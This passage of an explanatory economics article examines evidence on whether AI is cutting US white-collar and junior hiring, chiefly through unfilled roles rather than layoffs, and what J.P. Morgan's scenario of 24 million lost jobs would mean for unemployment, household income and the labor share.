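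If Ben and everyone like him took newly created jobs in hospitals, restaurants and construction, payrolls and unemployment would look normal even at the larger loss of 3.2 million a year. The loss would appear only as fewer people in office occupations and perhaps lower pay. A shift that large would be hard to miss in the household survey's figures by occupation, but a shift of 920,000 a year, spread over dozens of occupations, could go unrecognized for longer.

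### How unemployment can rise without layoffs

A simple formula shows how less hiring raises unemployment. In a steady state, the number of people who lose jobs each month equals the number of unemployed people who find them. This gives

u = s ÷ (s + f)

where *u* is the unemployment rate, *s* is the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month, and *f* is the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work in a month.

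Suppose *s* is 1.2% and *f* is 26%. The unemployment rate settles at 1.2 ÷ 27.2, or 4.4%. If employers leave more posts empty and the job-finding rate falls by a tenth, to 23.4%, the unemployment rate settles at 1.2 ÷ 24.6, or 4.9%. In a labor force of 170.5 million, that increase adds about 800,000 unemployed people, with no extra layoffs.

The average job search would get only about two weeks longer, going from 3.8 months to 4.3. Most job seekers wouldn't see that as a crisis, and many would blame themselves or bad luck. Unemployment would also rise fairly quickly, with about half the increase coming within three months and nine-tenths within about eight.

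The formula leaves out people who enter or leave the labor force, including graduates like Ben, who become unemployed without having lost a job. To include them, let *e* be the number of people who start looking for work each month after being outside the labor force, as a share of the labor force, and assume that an equal number of employed people retire. The rate becomes

u = (s + e) ÷ (s + f)

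If *e* is 0.1%, or about 170,000 people a month, the same fall in the job-finding rate raises unemployment from 4.8% to 5.3%.

People who give up looking for work lower the unemployment rate. If half of the 800,000 extra unemployed people in the first example stopped looking, the rate would be a little under 4.7% instead of 4.9%, although no more people would have jobs. The formula also treats all unemployed people alike. If the job-finding rate fell by half for new graduates and stayed the same for everyone else, the average rate would barely change.

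Finally, it assumes that *s* stays the same when hiring weakens. In practice, fewer people then quit without another job lined up, and employers may keep staff they aren't sure they can afford to replace. If *s* also fell by a tenth, from 1.2% to 1.08%, the unemployment rate would return to 4.4%, but people with jobs would be less likely to lose them and unemployed people would take longer to find work.

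Something similar may have happened to the first of these two rates. In November, 1.9 million people had been unemployed for less than five weeks, 623,000 fewer than a year earlier. So fewer people were becoming unemployed, or more of them were finding work within a few weeks. Either would help keep the unemployment rate low, but only a drop in the number of people becoming unemployed could hide weak hiring.

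### Slow growth in the labor force

Weak hiring is also easier to overlook when few people are joining the labor force. To keep the unemployment rate steady, employers need to add only enough jobs for the people who join:

jobs needed each month = monthly growth in the labor force × (1 − unemployment rate)

The US population aged 16 and over, not counting people in the armed forces or institutions such as prisons, grew by 117,000 in November. If 61.8% of these additional people join the labor force, the same share as in the whole population, the labor force grows by about 72,000. At an unemployment rate of 4%, about 69,000 of them would need jobs. Job growth averaged 67,000 a month over the previous year, which was almost enough.

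If the population were growing by 300,000 a month, perhaps because of higher immigration, employers would have to add about 178,000 jobs a month. If they added only 67,000, another 111,000 people would be unemployed every month, and the unemployment rate would rise by nearly 0.8 points in a year. Hiring that weak looks normal only when the population is growing slowly.

An aging population further lowers the number of new jobs needed to keep the unemployment rate steady. If retirements reduced labor force participation by 0.2 percentage points a year, the labor force would grow by only about 26,000 people a month, and 25,000 new jobs a month would be enough. AI could then reduce job growth by more than 40,000 a month from its recent pace without raising the unemployment rate.

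Payrolls and unemployment both fell in the November report, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists found the figures confusing. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called them very strong. He thought almost everyone who wanted a job already had one, so employers couldn't add many more. But Rainey thought unemployment had fallen for the wrong reason, because people had left the labor force, which was 1 million smaller than a year earlier.

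Most or all of that million is probably a statistical artifact. Each January the household survey adopts new population estimates from the Census Bureau, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't revise earlier months to match. The 2026 update alone lowered the participation rate by 0.4 points, according to the bureau's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. In a population of 276 million, that is about 1.1 million people. Without the update, the rate would have fallen about 0.2 points over the year instead of 0.6, too little to be statistically significant.

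The fall in unemployment from 4.1% in October to 4.0% in November was too small to show that the rate had really changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics needs a monthly change of about 0.2 percentage points to be confident of that, and it found only two such months between January 2024 and March 2026.

Weinberg's view fits the fall in the number of people who want a job but aren't looking. It fits the pay figures less well, because employers who can't find staff would normally raise pay, and hourly pay rose by less than prices. A shortage of workers and a shortage of openings can both slow job growth, so we can't tell which is responsible from payroll figures alone.

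### Asking employers directly

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would ask employers to report unfilled roles. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. According to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, the requirement would apply to publicly traded companies, federal agencies and any other companies the secretary of labor later chose to include.

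The employers would file figures with the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter, as Workplace Privacy Report (2025) explains. They would report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many "previously occupied positions" they had decided, substantially because of AI automation, not to refill. The department would then publish a report, according to Sen. Warner's office (2025).

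That wording covers Anna's post but not the planned eleventh one, which nobody had ever held. So a fast-growing company could use AI to avoid hiring thousands of people and still report no unfilled roles. Most law and accounting firms are partnerships, so they wouldn't have to report unless the secretary included them.

Companies would also have to decide what "substantially" means. When the insurer divides Anna's work between an AI system and nine colleagues, and its sales are also weak, the reason for not replacing her is a matter of opinion. Some managers may also prefer not to mention AI to staff or be keen to mention it to investors. The reports could still be useful if each company used the same method every quarter, because changes over time would be more reliable than the totals.

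The Senate bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, Representative Steven Horsford introduced a House version, H.R. 9352, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026).

Since 2025, New York State's layoff notice form has asked employers whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the cuts. The answers can help separate layoffs due to AI from other layoffs, but they don't cover unfilled roles, because employers file the form only when they are laying people off.

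A second bill in Congress, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act from Republican senator Jim Banks, has the same limit in its rule that employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), which covers a July Senate hearing on the bill, reports that the bill would also add questions to federal surveys about how employers use AI and which occupations it affects most. The Labor Department would monitor how workers move between affected jobs, and companies could volunteer data on their use of AI.

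Whether a survey detects missing hires depends heavily on the wording of its questions. The Census Bureau has asked businesses since 2023 whether they use AI, and in the winter of 2023–24 it also asked some of them whether AI had changed the number of people they employed. An insurer that had kept ten claims handlers and dropped plans for an eleventh could truthfully answer no. To detect the unfilled role, the Bureau would have to ask how many people the insurer would have employed without AI, and many managers wouldn't know.

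At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, proposed that the government link companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, and add each worker's occupation to the wage records employers already file. Researchers could then compare insurers that use AI with similar insurers that don't, and estimate how many claims handlers the insurers using AI would have hired without it. That estimate would include posts like the eleventh one without relying on managers' guesses. It could still be wrong if the insurers that adopted AI were already growing faster or slower than the rest.

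## What the evidence shows so far

AI has probably begun to reduce the hiring of young people for some office jobs in the United States. Researchers have not found large job losses across the economy. Where they do find losses, employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. It is still unclear how much AI has contributed, because interest rates rose, the pandemic hiring boom ended and remote work spread around the same time.

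Most studies measure changes since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare the most exposed with the rest. To test J.P. Morgan's claim about unfilled roles, researchers also have to count hires and departures separately.

### Junior staff at companies that adopt AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements to study about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

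From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms, according to the paper's May 2026 revision. Senior employment showed no such break.

Résumés record when each job began and ended, so they can be used to separate the roles of hiring and departures in the 9% fall. Adopters hired far fewer juniors. Their existing juniors became less likely to leave than those at other firms, whereas a wave of layoffs would have made them more likely to leave. Adopters' advertisements for junior posts also listed fewer of the tasks that AI can do, which links the fall to AI more closely than headcounts alone could.

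The main weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI, so a company that advertises for an AI specialist may already have planned to employ fewer junior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign of this in the two years before each firm's first such advertisement, and junior employment started to fall about two quarters after it. They also controlled for industry-wide changes affecting junior staff. Their measure misses companies whose employees use AI without a specialist, which probably makes the estimate too small.

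The early date is harder to explain, because few companies could have reorganized their work around AI within months of ChatGPT's release, when the models could do much less than they can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for junior roles they expected AI to take over, though they couldn't test this directly. If they are right, AI has not yet displaced some of these unfilled jobs, and employers may have to fill them if their forecast turns out to be wrong.

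### How young people find work

Economists at the Federal Reserve's regional banks have looked for the same pattern in the household survey. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco sorted occupations into three groups by exposure and compared workers aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. By their measure, young workers' employment share in the most exposed group fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, while their share in the other two groups held steady or grew.

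For young people entering the labor force, like Ben, the graduate the insurer never hired, the chance of going straight into one of the most exposed jobs had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. Young people already in exposed jobs had not become more likely to lose them and become unemployed.

Atkinson and Yamco calculated that if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people. They also warned that another factor correlated with exposure, such as education, could explain the result.

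In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that since late 2022, unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't leaving their jobs any faster.

That partly contradicts the Dallas study, in which unemployed people from exposed occupations found work about as often as everyone else. Difficulty finding work may have spread from first-time applicants to experienced workers after September 2025, when the Dallas data end, or the two studies may have measured it differently. Faster job loss is not the cause in either study.

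The household survey is not well suited to this question. It records an unemployed person's last occupation, so if Ben used to work in a café, he counts as an unemployed café worker, not a missing claims handler. It also includes so few young people in each group of occupations that Atkinson and Yamco had to average their figures over 12 months.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within each state using a much larger dataset of government records that link employers to their employees. After statistical adjustment, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. A drop in hiring was the main cause.

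Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against the number of young employees, which had fallen. An insurer that hires 10 beginners a year for a team of 50 has the same hiring rate as one that hires 20 for a team of 100.

This study's weakness is that it ranks industries, not occupations, so it groups an insurer's receptionists with its data analysts. Tucker also found some evidence that trends for young workers had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

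### Payroll records of workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists first published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later with data to June 2026. They use records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed group had about 89 at the end and the other had about 110, a reported shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

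About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. The 19% is therefore not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed.

Hiring again accounts for the difference. Both groups of young workers became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, and departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that other researchers found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California.

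Two findings suggest that AI was a cause. First, the losses were in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and young people's employment did not follow this pattern in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Second, employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. The state evidence is weaker because places with many AI users probably also had many technology companies that over-hired during the pandemic.

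The result depends a good deal on what is held constant. This table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Growth in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Scope for working from home | −15 points |
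| Share of college graduates in the occupation | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Controlling for education halves the estimate, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically significant. AI may be good at what colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Or something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The payroll data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the true figure could be between the two estimates or outside them.

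ADP's clients are also larger than the average American employer, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. The same comparison in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, showed a gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agreed closely within professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. The finding therefore looks fairly solid for corporate offices, but the 19% does not apply to the whole country.

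Other researchers have found similar signs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that Anthropic found tentative evidence of slower hiring in the same age group. Smith (2026) of the Dallas Fed concluded in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

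### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published a much larger figure. They estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its pre-pandemic path, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. Their report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, attributes the gap to people "not being hired in the first place".

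If white-collar employment had kept to its 2005–19 trend, it would have reached about 33.4 million. It was actually about 31.9 million, a gap of about 1.5 million jobs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so about 700,000 of the missing jobs once existed, like Anna's. The other 800,000, like the insurer's eleventh post, would have been added if growth had stayed on trend, but were never created.

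The answer depends heavily on the baseline, which is the number of jobs there "should" have been. Every row of the table uses the actual figure of 31.9 million jobs, and only the baseline changes. The rows for faster and slower growth change the growth rate for every year since the end of 2019. The row for a constant share assumes about 159 million payroll jobs in total.

| Baseline | Expected white-collar jobs | Missing jobs |
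|---|---|---|
| The 2005–19 trend | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Growth half a point a year faster than that trend | 34.5 million | 2.6 million |
| Growth half a point a year slower | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| The same number of jobs as in April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| The same share of all jobs as in April 2023 | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |

If growth would have been about 0.7 points a year slower without AI, no jobs are missing at all.

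There are good reasons to expect slower growth. In conference slides he presented for the Burning Glass Institute itself, Levanon (2026) noted that the working-age population had stopped growing. A trend that starts in 2005 projects forward from years when the supply of workers was growing. But those years also include the Great Recession, and a trend that started in 2010 would probably be steeper and give a larger gap.

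A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023. White-collar jobs fell from about 21% of all jobs to 20%. But April 2023 came soon after a hiring boom, so the share was probably unusually high then.

A gap in headcount could come from fewer hires or more layoffs, but the report also includes data on job advertisements, which are evidence about hiring. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it had barely changed in the broader economy.

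The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) attributes the decline to over-hiring, streamlining and automation, without estimating how much each contributed. The 1.5 million is therefore best treated as a rough measure of how weak office employment has been, and AI could account for most of it or very little.

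### Studies that find little or no effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviewed the evidence early in the year and cited national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

In a 2025 Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours in 11 occupations that seemed likely to be affected by AI early, including programmers, accountants and customer support staff. Pay and hours changed almost identically for workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two.

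That is strong evidence that, by 2024, chatbots had not harmed people already in these jobs, but much weaker evidence about people trying to get them, because applicants who are never hired have no workplace where they could use a chatbot. AI systems in 2024 also couldn't carry out long tasks alone.

The American study, by the policy research center the Budget Lab at Yale, measured in 2025 how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread, and the change had started before ChatGPT was released. This method would detect a large shift, but losing 170,000 jobs among young people would hardly alter the national mix, because that is about 0.1% of the labor force.

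*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the ADP study, also looked at the household survey in 2025 and found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. His two results are compatible. In the ADP records for all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% overall. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment makes little difference to the total.

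The most direct challenge to the findings on young workers comes from a newer paper, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). They used household survey data for June, July and August 2026, reasoning that new graduates look for work in summer and that 2026 might be the first year with enough AI in use for its effects to show. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

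Counting people who wanted a job but weren't classed as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but the rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026. So the lack of an increase can't simply be because large numbers of graduates had given up looking for work.

Graduates could still have lost office jobs without becoming unemployed. If Ben now works in a restaurant, he counts towards the job losses in the ADP study but isn't unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's. The survey may also be too small to detect the effect. On Atkinson and Yamco's figures, unemployment among people in their early twenties would rise by only about 1 percentage point even if nobody affected found other work. Still, Fairlie and Wu's result makes it hard to argue that AI had caused an employment crisis for graduates by the summer of 2026.

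### What employers and workers report

Fewer employers have cut jobs because of AI than expected to. In a McKinsey survey from about a year ago, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within 12 months. In this year's survey, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change in total employment because of AI (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*).

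These are shares of respondents, not of jobs, so the 14% could include both a bank that left 5,000 posts empty and a firm that left two. The 14% also combines layoffs and unfilled roles.

NTD's *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say* reports on another survey, in which 61% of employers said they were not replacing junior roles with AI, 14% were discussing it and 25% were unsure. But "replacing" suggests a deliberate swap, so an employer who hires fewer beginners because existing staff get more done might not answer yes.

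Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, reports that two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. Reported job cuts are few despite this widespread use, which is consistent with J.P. Morgan's view that AI mostly changes work within jobs.

Workers also report few job losses. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or advancement through it.

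Taken literally, the 3% figure would mean nearly 5 million American workers, far more than any other evidence suggests. In a sample this size, 3% is fewer than 40 people, and some of them may have been mistaken about why they lost their jobs. The survey also misses people like Ben, who never learn that AI took a job from them.

### Other explanations

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates can explain much of the general weakness in job growth and some of the Burning Glass gap. EPI's *Class of 2026* attributes much of young graduates' trouble to the low hires rate across the economy, and notes that high-tech industries haven't had large job losses from AI.

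Interest rates explain less well why young people did worse in AI-exposed jobs than in others. Some of the work most sensitive to rates, such as construction, has little exposure to AI. The ADP gap is still 18 points when interest-rate sensitivity is held constant, although the available measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Tucker, however, estimates that monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025.

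Two economists at the St. Louis Fed tried to separate the effect of AI from that of the general slowdown. They attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. That demand is an indirect measure of AI's effect on unemployment, because an employer who advertises for AI skills isn't necessarily replacing anyone.

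Over-hiring after the pandemic could account for a good part of the 700,000 white-collar jobs lost since April 2023. Many companies, especially in technology, hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. This explanation also fits the main finding of Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), given in their title, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much of their result this could explain. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and by November 2022 the two groups were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came afterwards. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the result, so a correction in the technology industry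 can't be the main cause, though it may still matter for graduates with particular degrees. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks new research by college major strengthens the case that AI is a cause but does not rule out the technology correction.

**Tax rules on research spending.** From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software development, over several years instead of taking it all in the year they spent the money. This made programmers more expensive to employ. The change could explain some lost software jobs, but hardly the losses in customer service. It also gave companies no obvious reason to keep senior programmers and stop hiring junior ones. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the ADP gap kept growing.

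Offshoring a job looks the same in US data as leaving it unfilled. For example, a company that has learned to manage staff remotely may hire its next junior programmer in Bangalore. But offshoring can't easily explain losses among bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, who mostly have to be on site. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers exposed to AI did worse even in occupations that can't be done from home. Offshoring therefore isn't the only cause, but this finding doesn't show how many of the missing programming jobs went abroad.

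Remote work is the most serious alternative explanation to AI, because it would produce the same split between young and experienced office workers. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, so employers with remote teams may prefer experienced people. IntuitionLabs cites a New York Fed analysis in which remote work could explain 64% of the increase in unemployment among young graduates. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to how much work could be done remotely.

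In the ADP data, accounting for remote work only reduces the gap from 18 points to 15. But researchers who used online profiles and job advertisements found that accounting for remote work weakened the link with AI considerably. The effects of remote work and AI are also hard to separate, because firms that took up remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later. Remote work is a weaker explanation for why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks.

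### Unfilled roles and the 24 million

J.P. Morgan's claim that much of the adjustment could come through unfilled roles has good support so far. Résumés, payroll records, government employment records and household surveys have different weaknesses, but all point to weaker hiring rather than more departures. Even if AI is a minor cause, employers have been able to shrink their junior staff without many layoffs.

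Employers' cuts have been small so far. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, firms that adopted AI took six quarters to reduce junior staff by 9% relative to other firms, and junior staff are only part of a workforce. If two-thirds of the 24 million lost jobs were American, employers would have to cut all knowledge work by 4.5% in a single year. Attrition could easily cover the cuts made from 2023 to 2026, but that doesn't show it could cover cuts this large.

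The studies provide even less evidence about the total of 24 million. Most of them measure differences between groups, which economists can't add up to get a national loss. Suppose AI reduced employment by 5% in every occupation. A comparison between exposed and less exposed jobs would show no effect. Or suppose 100 graduates who would have become claims handlers become nurses instead. The comparison would show 100 fewer people in one group and 100 more in the other, although total employment hadn't changed.

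The Burning Glass figure is a national total, so it can be roughly compared with the pace of US job losses in the scenario. If AI had caused the whole gap of 1.5 million, and the gap had opened evenly since April 2023, AI would have displaced about 36,000 jobs a month. That is less than half of the scenario's 77,000 a month if the US share of losses is 19%, and about an eighth of its 267,000 a month if the share is two-thirds.

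Displacement of 36,000 jobs a month, or about 430,000 a year, doesn't refute the scenario, because the pace may speed up. If 16 million American jobs disappeared over five years and the annual loss doubled each year, the first year's loss would be about 520,000. The same evidence would therefore fit both the start of the bank's scenario and a slow, mild adjustment that never comes near it. Which one happens depends mainly on whether businesses end up spending $2.4 trillion a year on AI and how much of that spending replaces people. Employment records from years when they spent a small fraction of that amount can't settle either question.

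## What the scenario would mean for the US economy

If two-thirds of the 24 million losses fell in the United States and nobody affected found other work, the country would lose jobs about two-thirds as fast as in the Great Recession, and for more than twice as long. Many of these workers would find other jobs, so unemployment would probably rise much less. Lower pay, slower careers for young people and damage to cities that depend on office work could outlast the rise in unemployment.

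### The bank's comparisons with the past

J.P. Morgan's strategists put US losses at about 2% of payrolls a year, which they said was more than four times the pace of manufacturing job losses in the 2000s. Official figures support that comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Figure 10. Manufacturing wage and salary employment, 1996–2016 and projected 2026* shows manufacturing employment falling from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010, an average of 580,000 jobs a year. Total payrolls in 2000 were 131.8 million, according to *Table 971. Manufacturing Industries—Employment by Industry*, so the manufacturing losses equaled about 0.44% of total payrolls a year.

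The bank also said the losses would approach the pace of the Great Recession, though this comparison is less close. Goodman and Mance (2011) report in *Employment loss and the 2007–09 recession* that payrolls fell by 8.8 million, or 6.4%, between January 2008 and February 2010. Over those 25 months, the decline averaged 3.1% a year.

| Episode | Jobs lost | Length | Payrolls at the start | Loss per year, as a share of payrolls |
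|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 2000–2010 | 5.8 million | 10 years | 131.8 million | 0.44% |
| Great Recession | 8.8 million | 25 months | 137.6 million | 3.1% |
| The scenario, with a two-thirds US share | 16 million | 5 years | 158.6 million | 2.0% |

The payroll figure for the recession is the 2007 average, and the figure for the scenario is from July 2026. Both come from FRED's *All Employees, Total Nonfarm (PAYNSA)*.

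In the recession's first nine months, payrolls fell by only 1.2%, more slowly than in the scenario. After the financial crisis hit, employers shed an average of 712,000 jobs a month from October 2008 to March 2009, compared with 267,000 in the scenario. The scenario looks worse than the recession mainly because it lasts for five years, which brings its total job losses to nearly twice the recession's.

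If the US share were one-third, which is easier to defend, the losses would be 1% of payrolls a year. That is a little over twice the pace of the manufacturing losses and a third of the pace of losses in the recession.

### Jobs lost and people out of work

A bigger problem with the comparison to the Great Recession is that the 8.8 million is a net fall in employment, while the scenario counts displaced jobs without subtracting new ones. If a bank clerk lost her job in 2008 and a hospital hired her for a newly created one, total payrolls didn't change, so she isn't part of the 8.8 million. The scenario would still count her old job as displaced.

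The manufacturing comparison is fairer, because a machinist who became a truck driver still counts as a loss to manufacturing. Manufacturing employment fell by 19.6% between 2000 and 2007, while total payrolls grew by 4.4%. But the manufacturing figure is net of any jobs that new factories created, whereas the scenario ignores new knowledge jobs.

The table below shows what happens if some of the 3.2 million people affected each year find work within the year. It assumes that they take newly created jobs, since otherwise they would only take jobs that other job seekers would have filled. The last column also assumes that the same share of those still out of work find jobs in each later year.

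| Share who find work within a year | Net jobs lost in the first year | Share of payrolls | Compared with the pace of the Great Recession | People still out of work after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 million | 2.0% | Two-thirds | 16 million |
| One-half | 1.6 million | 1.0% | One-third | 3.1 million |
| Three-quarters | 0.8 million | 0.5% | One-sixth | 1.1 million |

If half of those out of work find jobs each year, their number levels off at a little over 3 million, because by then about as many people are finding jobs as are losing or missing out on them. That would add about 1.8 percentage points to the unemployment rate if everyone kept looking. If three-quarters find jobs each year, the increase would be about 0.6 points.

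Government surveys of people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years give some idea of which row is realistic. In January 2010, about half of those who had lost such jobs in the previous three years were working again. In January 2024, when the labor market was healthy, about two-thirds were. So one-half is plausible for a bad period, while three-quarters within a single year looks optimistic, at least for experienced workers.

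### Household income and spending

JP Morgan puts the average pay of American knowledge workers at $85,000, so 3.2 million missing jobs would cost households $272 billion in the first year, or 4.5% of all knowledge workers' pay. People who find other work recover some of that, but often not all. The sectors least exposed to AI, such as health care, food services and construction, tend to pay less than those most exposed, according to PIMCO, a large bond investment firm.

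If three-quarters of the people affected found new jobs at 30% lower pay, net job losses would be a quarter of the gross figure, but the group's total pay would fall by nearly half. Counting only the people out of work would therefore leave out much of the harm.

Ramírez and colleagues are more hopeful about pay, since they expect about 60% of growing employment to be in the best-paid 40% of jobs. But roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, and only about one in seven workers who have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining. A claims handler might eventually earn more as a nurse, but in the meantime she has to pay for nursing school or take a job in a shop.

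When households earn less, they spend less, so other people lose work. During the Great Recession, consumers saved more and cut back on electronics, travel and restaurant meals. Goodman and Mance report that retailers lost 1.0 million jobs during the recession, and leisure and hospitality lost 454,000.

J.P. Morgan Private Bank described a similar chain of effects from mass AI unemployment in early 2026. Wages and consumption would fall first, pulling down gross domestic product (GDP), and then higher productivity would lift the economy to new highs. The bank saw a risk that companies could make things more cheaply while fewer people could afford them. It also noted that people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession can expect the same kind of work to return, but if AI has taken over that work, unemployment could rise and stay high until people have retrained.

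Unfilled roles should weaken the first part of this chain. When the insurer doesn't replace Anna, her nine colleagues keep their pay and have less reason to fear for their jobs than they would after layoffs. Ben, the graduate who would have joined the team, has no mortgage to default on. He stays with his parents and puts off renting an apartment or buying a car.

The insurer still pays $85,000 less in wages, however. Ben's starting salary would have been only part of that. The rest is the raises other employees would have received through promotions if somebody had moved up into Anna's post.

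Unemployment benefits would replace little of the lost pay. If employers laid off all 3.2 million people and each drew $450 a week for 26 weeks, households would get back about $37 billion, or a seventh of what they lost. Unfilled roles cause less panic than layoffs, but they also bring less help, because a graduate like Ben, who never had the job, can't claim anything. His parents may support him, but not every graduate has parents who can.

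### Profits and the labor share

The *labor share* is the part of the economy's income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of companies, buildings and machines. The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year. If 16 million people earning $85,000 lost their jobs, none of them found other work and output stayed the same, workers would lose $1.36 trillion a year, and the labor share would fall by about 4 percentage points.

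That would be a large fall in five years, and it would add to a long decline. PIMCO describes the US labor share as broadly stable from the 1940s until around 1980 and falling since, especially since 2000. In 2025 it reached its lowest level in decades of records, while workers' pay grew only about 1% faster than prices, as PIMCO noted in an earlier analysis. During the computer boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, office workers became more productive, their pay kept up, and the labor share rose.

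It is less obvious whose profits would rise. Employers in the bank's scenario spend as much on AI as they save in wages, so their profits would rise only if the rest of that spending pays off and competitors don't force them to pass the gain on to customers. AI companies receive the money but have to spend most of it on chips, electricity and loan payments.

PIMCO thinks the biggest technology companies are well placed to keep more of the money. They can see how customers use their models and so learn what work the models are replacing, which may help them charge more. A price war between AI companies would leave them with less.

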